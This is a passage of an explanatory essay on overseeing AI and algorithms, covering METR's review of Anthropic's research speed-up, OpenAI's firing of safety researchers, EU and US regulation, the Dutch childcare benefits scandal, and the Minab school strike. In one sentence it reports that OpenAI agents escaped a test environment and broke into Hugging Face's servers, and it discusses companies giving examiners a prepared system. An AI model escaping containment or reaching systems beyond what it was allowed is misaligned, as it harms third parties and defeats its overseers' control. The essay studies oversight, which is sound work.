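The most thorough recent attempt to look inside a company came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and test scores. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

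METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Faster progress means that safeguards such as monitors and review rules need adjusting sooner to a more capable model.

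The evaluators could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private documents. Its public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI was accelerating the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

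METR had much less freedom to show its evidence. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is commercial, but it is also to some extent about safety if faster competitors would be dangerous.

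The dispute has since reached the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full text, and the company refused. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The same day, 4 December, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason is a weaker objection to this request, because a committee that keeps the text private would not be informing competitors.

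Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff, only powers that Anthropic can take away, and close social ties to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed such ties, which might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit, and it shares a building with some AI companies' staff.

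METR's record partly answers this. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it again published findings awkward for the company. Its terms of access have also improved. When *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, Anthropic made no redactions but could have vetoed publication. But Gyges is right about authority. METR can disagree with Anthropic in public, but it cannot make the company disclose evidence or change a safeguard.

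Cotra's objection would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. She argues that outsiders can't simply verify companies' claims about loss-of-control risk, because the science is too young to have settled methods for measuring that risk. Other researchers need to see the evidence to develop such methods, and an auditor's private judgement doesn't give them access to it.

AI companies can be more open in at least some cases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models. METR reported that, apart from redactions it had marked, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The report assessed the risk of misaligned agents, which may be easier to discuss publicly than a company's methods for speeding up its research.

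### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

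OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, also gives the researchers' side. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests.

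Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not explained which information the three mishandled or how. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a safety organisation. But in an open letter of 8 October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three warned that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They had an interest in making that claim, but even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, employees who are unsure what they can share may tell an evaluator less than they are allowed to. Written rules on what staff may share with METR, published before an investigation starts, would protect both the company's secrets and the staff who answer questions.

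### What governments can see

Governments, unlike METR, can make disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, has the most extensive rules on companies' internal use of AI. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risk from internal use and provide quarterly summaries. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The law also protects whistleblowers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under the AI Act, calls on developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks.

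According to Carlucci and colleagues, neither of these rules defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight or generally requires companies to disclose how their safeguards perform from month to month. A regulator may therefore know that a company has human reviewers but not that each now has five times as much code to read.

US federal oversight of AI safety has relied heavily on companies' cooperation. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Companies also let government institutes in the United States and Britain test models before release, but the institutes' access can be incomplete. Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI had no obligation to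 follow the institute's advice.

After the Hugging Face break-in, even the existing reporting duties were unclear to some legislators. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee asked the British government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether it still considered voluntary commitments sufficient.

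### Regulating the company instead of the model

Pre-release tests are designed to judge a particular model or product. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Brundage argues that governments and evaluators should pay much more attention to the company as a whole. Several of his reasons concern facts that no test of a model can reveal. For example, a thief's chance of stealing the model depends partly on how quickly the company patches its software and whether employees use personal phones for work. Similarly, a stream of questions about software flaws may be harmful or harmless depending on who is asking, and it may take an investigations team to find out.

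Testing at release also misses how a company uses a model before then. A company may never sell its most capable model and instead use it to help build the next one. METR's assessment is a good example of evaluating the company instead, because it looks at the speed of Anthropic's research, which is a property of the company and not of any one model.

Brundage's hardest case is what he calls "the Volkswagen problem", after the cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. A company might give examiners a specially prepared system, and testing that system more thoroughly would not reveal the substitution. Examiners would need to read internal documents and talk to staff. However, a company willing to cheat on a test could also withhold documents, so this works only if examiners have a legal right to them. METR had no such right at Anthropic, which could decline its individual requests.

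One objection is that a company with excellent policies can still release a dangerous model. Brundage agrees that examiners must sometimes study individual systems, partly because they cannot otherwise tell whether a company follows its own policies. He would include evidence about systems in a broader "organizational safety case", a structured argument that the company as a whole keeps its risks acceptable. He also acknowledges levels above the company, such as countries. An assessment of one company will not show what happens when several compete or when their products interact.

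He also argues that outside examiners, who have limited time, can examine a company's policies more thoroughly than its models because the policies change more slowly. When he wrote, Anthropic had updated its safety policy at most four times, and other leading companies had updated theirs less often, while each had launched more than four systems. But in the FRAM patterns, a review rule that stays the same while the model and the amount of code change contributes to correlated drift. Examiners would therefore need to check both that a company follows its policy and that the policy still suits its current models.

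### Rules that arrive late

Legislation is even slower. The low end of Rasmussen's range for how long US regulators take to write a rule is six years. If AI continued to improve at twice its earlier pace, it would advance as much in those six years as it would have in 12 at the old rate, and the rule would be designed for models that nobody used any more.

Regulators can reduce this problem by specifying the goal and leaving the method open, as an STPA constraint does. For example, a law could require a company to be able to halt an agent before its damage became permanent. Such a law would not need rewriting whenever agents became faster. But the regulator would need to judge whether the company could halt its agents in time, which takes expertise and current data.

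Carlucci and colleagues propose regular reports that could supply the data. Companies would disclose how much of their agents' activity they monitor, how long they take to act on an alert, how much agent-written code there is per reviewer, and how many permission exceptions they have granted and for how long. The public would get totals or redacted figures, while an auditor such as a national AI safety institute would see the full data in confidence. This would also offer a way to resolve the dispute between Anthropic and Byrne's committee. The reports would work far better for drift, which builds up over months, than for an agent that does permanent damage in 40 minutes.

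The remaining option is to slow the technology. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and White's letter mentions his later proposal for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Enforcing such a limit would require an outside body that could measure how fast each company was moving. METR had unusually good access, yet its plausible values still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, which suggests that such measurement would be hard.

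## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Governments also use algorithms on their own citizens, and the same state then runs the system, writes the rules and hears the complaints. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded sums that many could not afford. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications by risk, and civil servants reviewed those with the highest scores. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

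Estimates of the number of victims differ. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that more than 26,000 families were wrongly accused. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims by June 2021. About 583,000 households received the benefit.

### How the model chose applications

The Dutch state pays part of a family's childcare costs in advance, usually before checking the claim, and recovers any excess later. A small mistake in an application can therefore leave parents in debt to the state. The director of the tax authority's benefits division said the model was meant to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments.

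The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), reconstructed how the model worked:

1. Staff trained it on past applications that they knew to be correct or incorrect.
2. The training produced a scorecard with several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and a number of points for each.
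3. Every month the model applied the scorecard to new applications and changes. Each received a score between 0 and 1, which was higher the more it resembled past incorrect applications.
4. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to caseworkers for manual review.

The tax authority also described the last step differently. It said that caseworkers in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that.

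The caseworker knew that the model had ranked an application as risky, but could not see which indicators, such as a distant nursery or the parent's nationality, had produced the score. She therefore could not judge whether the suspicion made sense, and could only search the file for something wrong.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The investigators found records of its use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. Not being Dutch raised the score, but could not make it high on its own. Foreign parents are entitled to the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, but the model did not check whether they did. The investigators concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. By then the tax authority had dropped the indicator, because retraining had shown that it no longer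 helped predict errors.

### What happened to a flagged family

A caseworker could hold back the payment and ask the parents for documents. Amnesty International found that parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. The caseworker could also label the parents as fraudsters, however small the error. The tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit if a signature was missing from the nursery contract, or if the parents had paid their own share of the costs late or only in part.

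A hypothetical example shows how harsh the all-or-nothing rule was. A nursery charges €12,000 a year and the state covers 90 per cent, so a mother receives €10,800 and must pay the remaining €1,200 herself. She pays only €1,000. If her benefit depended on the costs actually paid, she would be entitled to 90 per cent of €11,800, or €10,620, and would have to repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she must repay the full €10,800, 60 times as much. A wealthy family with the same nursery bill would have to repay only about €4,000 for the same mistake, because the state covers a third of its costs.

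The tax authority made things worse by assuming, without checking, that many of the parents it had labelled as fraudsters had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. It assumed this of any who had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, and did not let them repay in instalments. Officials used the €3,000 limit to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. The mother in the example is over both limits.

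Families lost their homes, and some parents separated. Leysner, a student with three children under six, received a bill for more than €100,000, according to *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*. Her ordeal lasted nine years.

### How much of the harm came from the model

Leysner's bill arrived in 2012, a year before the tax authority began using the model, so the model cannot have selected her. Dobbe writes that AI systems played a central role in the scandal. Amnesty International's report on the model describes it more cautiously, as a small but important part of the scandal.

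The model also seems to have selected too few applications to have played a large role. If caseworkers reviewed 100 high-scoring applications a month, it selected at most 7,200 between 2013 and 2018, far fewer than the number of parents who came forward. The total could be much higher if caseworkers instead checked every application that scored above 0.8.

Officials found many other suspects without the model. A special team investigated organised fraud, often by looking into childcare providers and the parents who used them. Staff also searched their databases by nationality. In one case, an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led them to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

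Political pressure pushed the tax authority to be harsh. It had focused increasingly on fraud since 2011, especially after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The authority also had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their costs, so it had a reason to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was correct.

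The repayment rule was the main reason small errors became ruinous debts. Without the model, the tax authority would have checked different families, and probably fewer foreign ones, but it would have treated those it caught just as harshly. With a proportionate rule, the model would still have discriminated, but the mother in the example would have owed €180.

The fines reflect this mixture of causes. In December 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million, partly for the nationality indicator and partly for the tax authority's unneeded records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. A fine of €3.7 million followed in April 2022 for a database of fraud signals that the tax authority had kept for years without a legal basis (Holla, *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG*, 2023).

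### Where the complaints went

Several controllers above the caseworker could have stopped the practice. Each needed to know what was happening to families, and complaints were the main source of that information.

| Controller | Control actions | What happened to the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Approve, hold payment, label as fraud | Parents' questions often went unanswered |
| Managers of the benefits division | Set working rules and targets | Money recovered from innocent parents counted as success |
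| Ministry of Finance | Direct the tax authority | Outside warnings from 2016 and 2017 had little effect for years |
| Parliament | Pass laws, question ministers | Members could not find out how the model worked |
| Administrative courts | Overturn decisions | Judges accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019 |
| Data protection authority | Investigate, fine | The tax authority gave it a wrong answer |

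Dobbe analyses the case with the four conditions for control that Leveson took from Ashby. The tax authority could act on families, but its process model left out what a false accusation would do to their finances and health. It therefore had no safety constraint against such harm and did not look for signs of it. He argues that with a proper process model, officials would have required a fair way to contest an accusation.

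The managers' feedback was misleading. A target that counts euros recovered does not distinguish €10,800 taken from an honest mother from €10,800 taken from a criminal. The model's training may have had a similar flaw. If some of the "incorrect" examples were applications that caseworkers had rejected over a missing signature, the model would have learned to flag similar families.

In 2016 and 2017, four public bodies warned the ministry that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. One of them, the National Ombudsman, also published a report in August 2017 on 232 families whom the benefits division had treated with disproportionate harshness.

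The courts should have been the parents' best protection, but parents had to contest decisions that nobody had properly explained to them. The administrative division of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, also accepted that a parent who had not paid her full share of the childcare costs was entitled to nothing. Officials could take each judgment in the tax authority's favour as confirmation that their practice was lawful. In October 2019 the court changed its position and allowed benefits in proportion to the costs parents had paid. The statute had not changed, so the court could have read it that way earlier.

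The data protection authority received a tip in April 2017 that the tax authority was recording second nationalities and perhaps using nationality to select parents for checks. The tax authority replied in July that it did neither, and its benefits director did not correct this until April 2019. Relying on written answers from the organisation it supervises can easily delay a regulator's investigation by years. The investigators made more progress once they visited the offices, questioned staff and inspected the systems.

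Parliament appointed a committee of inquiry in July 2020. Its report that December, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned the following month, and the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. In 2021 some parents still faced years of waiting for the money.

The caseworkers mostly worked within the rules, and the damage came from how those rules combined with a budget target and deferential courts. This supports the systems-of-systems view. But the failure was not purely emergent, since the nationality indicator was unlawful by itself and a competent audit of the model could have found it. Much of the harm could also have happened without an algorithm.

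### Green's case against rules that require a human

A common response to such scandals is to require human oversight, but the Dutch model already had a human reviewer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that prescribe some form of human oversight. Green uses the term to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a result, which is a kind of local oversight. He argues that these policies have two flaws.

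The first is that people are bad at the task. Police in London judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from the scores of risk-prediction tools, but mostly to detain defendants whom the tool would release. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations do not reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

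The second flaw follows from the first: if reviewers cannot correct an algorithm, requiring human review makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, when sentencing. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness but was reassured that judges kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and that if it does change sentences, the court's doubts still apply.

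Having a human reviewer also lets an agency promote an algorithm's accuracy while playing down its role in decisions. Austria's employment service described the algorithm it used to sort job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it said the algorithm was only a "second opinion". If something goes wrong, the official who approved the result can be blamed, much as Uber's operator was in Tempe.

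Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages, rather than removing the human and leaving the algorithm in charge. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. If it plans to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that they can do the job and that the algorithm improves their decisions. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would fail at this stage, with or without a reviewer. Second, the agency would publish its justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval.

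In the Dutch case, the first stage would have forced the tax authority to explain why it needed the nationality indicator, which it could not do when the data protection authority asked. At the second stage, parliament might well have approved the model, because Dutch politicians wanted a tougher line on benefit fraud in 2013. The repayment rule was not an algorithm, so Green's procedure would have covered it only if reviewers had asked what happened to people after the model selected them.

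### When a human reviewer can help

One reply to Green is that many reviewers fail because their employers give them an impossible job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) use four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct (she must not be exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job well. The Dutch caseworker had the power to approve an application, but she did not know why the model had selected it, and she worked for an organisation that needed to recover money. Her failure is therefore weak evidence about what a well-informed reviewer could do.

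The best evidence for this reply in Green's own survey comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The evaluation observed experienced staff doing their ordinary work and was not a controlled experiment, so we cannot tell which of their advantages helped them catch the errors.

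The experiments are less encouraging. Green accepts that an algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people usually override it in the wrong cases. In one experiment, showing people how a model worked made them worse at noticing its mistakes. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output have not eliminated automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. An agency therefore has to test whether its reviewers catch errors, because giving them more information is not enough.

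The time overseers have also matters. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They asked for a clear role, insight into how the system reached its grades, and contact with other overseers. The workshops were meant to collect ideas for better interfaces, so they do not show whether these changes would help people catch more errors.

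Green and his critics could agree on a practical test. Before relying on reviewers, the tax authority could have mixed some correct applications with artificially high scores into their work and counted how many they wrongly rejected. A high count would be a reason to change the review or abandon the model.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits, or to reclaim them, as high-risk. A model like the Dutch one would probably be covered. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

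- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The hidden indicators in the Dutch model would be hard to reconcile with the third point. The second point is weaker because reviewers can know about automation bias and still give in to it.

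Other articles cover the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and suspend its use and alert the provider if it finds a serious risk. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment must identify who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them.

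These duties require more than the lone reviewer Green criticises and would repair some of the broken feedback. They fall short of his proposal because a public body does not have to get democratic approval for its assessment or prove that its reviewers catch errors. They would also not have changed the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to take effect for benefit systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It also relaxed a general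 duty on organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI, so that they now need only take measures to support such knowledge. However, bodies that protect fundamental rights can now request an organisation's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it for them where necessary.

Until December 2027, Dutch parents must rely mainly on older law, including the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In August 2025 the data protection authority urged the tax authority to plan how to test its automated selection tools against that restriction, in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025). The tax authority was still under intensified supervision in March 2026, when the data protection authority sent the finance ministry Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie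 van de Belastingdienst* (2026), a reassessment of how the tax authority organises its privacy work.

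## The Minab school strike and human approval of military targets

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used only for military purposes, so its oversight duties do not apply when armed forces choose targets. They rely instead on their own rules and on a person who approves each target. A strike on a primary school in Iran in 2026 raised the question of how much that approval protects civilians, though much of the evidence about what went wrong is still secret.

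### What is established

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The news agency AP (2026) reconstructed the day from satellite images, video and interviews. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children when the school was hit. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

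The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016 it gained a fence separating it from the base, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, says these changes were visible in commercial satellite images.

AP found that at least one US missile struck the school. Fragments at the site matched the Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", but in July he accepted that old intelligence or a US mistake could have been the cause.

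A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government rejected the report. If the mission is right about the aim, the missile hit its intended target, and the mistake was in choosing that target.

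US forces used AI in the campaign. Their main targeting software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Its use in the campaign does not establish that it played any role in the school strike.

### What officials have told reporters

Press reports, mostly based on anonymous officials, give a fairly consistent account of how the school became a target. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database. Twenty-five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) repeated these reports in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 13 July, with the caveat "if accurate".

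US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then created the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to CNN's sources in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Harici reports that the target database contained automatic warnings that the intelligence was old, and that a senior officer had to approve each addition to a strike list. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings, Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

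The reports differ most on AI's role in the strike. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the school as a target and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, according to a summary in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). But in March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites both this statement and critics who blame overreliance on AI. Bloomberg's report came seven months after the officials' statement and drew on people involved in the internal review, so its sources may have known more.

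Staff cuts may also have contributed. Hegseth had shrunk a Pentagon office for protecting civilians, which then stopped updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant told AP that the lists were already known to be out of date when he worked there, so the cuts did not create the problem.

### What is still unknown

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April, and the senators asked for it by 20 July. In October, Bloomberg reported that officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

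Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether any AI system had a role in choosing the school. Maven may have recommended it, displayed an entry that people had already selected, or played no part. Even if Maven recommended it, the officers might have approved the same entry had it appeared on a printed list.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Neither company's statement rules out that the software recommended the school. By May, the US military had barred Anthropic from providing it with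 services because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

The military may not always know whether AI was used in a particular strike. When journalists asked about AI in specific airstrikes, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

It is also unclear who approved the target, how long that person looked at it and whether they saw the warnings. The UN mission counted two missiles, while Just Security describes three. Just Security also asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile hit.

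### What an approver can check at 1,000 targets a day

Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggests which unit should attack a target, from what direction and with what weapon, and a commander can choose an option by clicking on a screen. With Claude built in, users could generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. O'Connor reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

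A single officer approving every target in turn that day would have had 86 seconds for each. But the administration had spent weeks planning the war, and several officers may have shared the work, so we cannot tell from the pace how long anyone spent on the school. We also cannot conclude from it that haste caused the strike, since the reported errors in the data began years earlier. Outdated data can also mislead a military that isn't using AI. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an old map.

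The pace is more useful for working out which mistakes an approver could catch. In the US targeting process, staff develop a target, which includes confirming its current use. A commander decides on it two phases later, and most of what the commander knows about the target comes from other people's work.

| What must be true | What the approver can do | Whose work the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
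| The target fits the orders | Compare the file with the orders | Senior commanders |
| The coordinates match the building | Compare them with a map or image | Target developers |
| The building is still military | Check the date of the evidence and ask for new images | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| The site is not protected | Search the no-strike list | Staff who update the list |
| The attack is lawful | Read the lawyer's advice | Military lawyers, who rely on the same target data |

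An approver can catch a mismatch between two records in front of her, such as a wrong digit in one set of coordinates. If all the records share an error, she needs evidence from outside them to find it. Just Security notes that a lawyer who reviewed the school using the old classification would not have found the mistake.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target and that mistakes will follow. More time helps only if the approver can use it to get better evidence. Suppose five of 1,000 database entries are out of date. An officer who only rereads the entries will approve all five, whether she has 86 seconds or an hour for each.

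Suppose analysts compare every site with a recent satellite image and need ten minutes for each. The work takes about 167 hours, so seven analysts on duty around the clock could finish it in a day. These numbers are invented, but an independent check seems possible even at this pace. The approver cannot arrange it alone, however, because people higher in the organisation decide how many analysts to employ and what images they get.

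### Does a final click give meaningful control?

Campaigners and diplomats often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons, because a soldier who presses a button without understanding the attack has control in name only. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018):

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
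- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person also recognises that others can rightly hold them responsible for the outcome.

Both conditions apply to the machine and to the people and organisations around it. For a military target, tracking requires that the decision to attack would change if the building became a school. If the press reports are accurate, the targeting process failed this test, because the building's use had changed about ten years earlier and the database had not been updated. Human approval at the end does not fix this if the person approving the target sees only the database.

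Investigators can identify who clicked to approve the strike, but tracing also requires a responsible person who understood what the system might do. An officer who assumed that the data were current would not meet this condition, but a senior commander who knew about the warnings and overrode them might. The strike could then be traceable to such a person even though the process did not track whether its target was a school.

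The definition does not specify how much an officer must understand or how quickly a database must reflect a change. A military would have to set its own limits, for instance by rejecting any target without an image from the past month. It would also need to record what the software recommended and what the approver saw, or nobody could show afterwards that the tracing condition had been met.

### The case for relying on the commander

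Some people would rather hold commanders responsible than redesign the wider system. A commander can already demand new images, refuse a target or slow the campaign. International law requires anyone who plans an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If investigators spread the blame across database managers, software companies and budget officials, no individual may feel obliged to stop a doubtful strike.

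Just Security accepts part of this argument. It says that a human must remain accountable when a target is approved and that nobody can delegate the legal duty of verification to an algorithm. It suggests prosecuting any failure under Article 92 of the US military's legal code, which covers dereliction of duty and would not require proof that anyone meant to hit a school.

The reported warnings strengthen the case for command responsibility. If senior commanders knew that the data were old, one cautious officer could have saved the children by ordering a new image. The strike would then be only partly an emergent failure, because the people making the last check had the information they needed.

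But if the warnings never reached the person who approved the target, the threat of punishment could not have made that person more careful about this building. Command responsibility in international criminal law also covers only subordinates' crimes that a military commander knew or should have known about. Just Security argues that an attack based on outdated data, by people who did not know the building was a school, would probably not be a war crime.

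Holding commanders responsible also depends on finding out what happened. Cohen reported that the military normally reviews the effects of a notable strike in three stages, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third and most thorough stage for Minab. A US official told him that the independent inquiry had replaced it. Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides.

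Militaries can combine the two approaches by holding the commander responsible for every target and giving her a database that blocks old entries until someone has checked them. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. The AI could catch another converted building if it examines new images, but not if it relies on the same old records.

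### What governments have agreed

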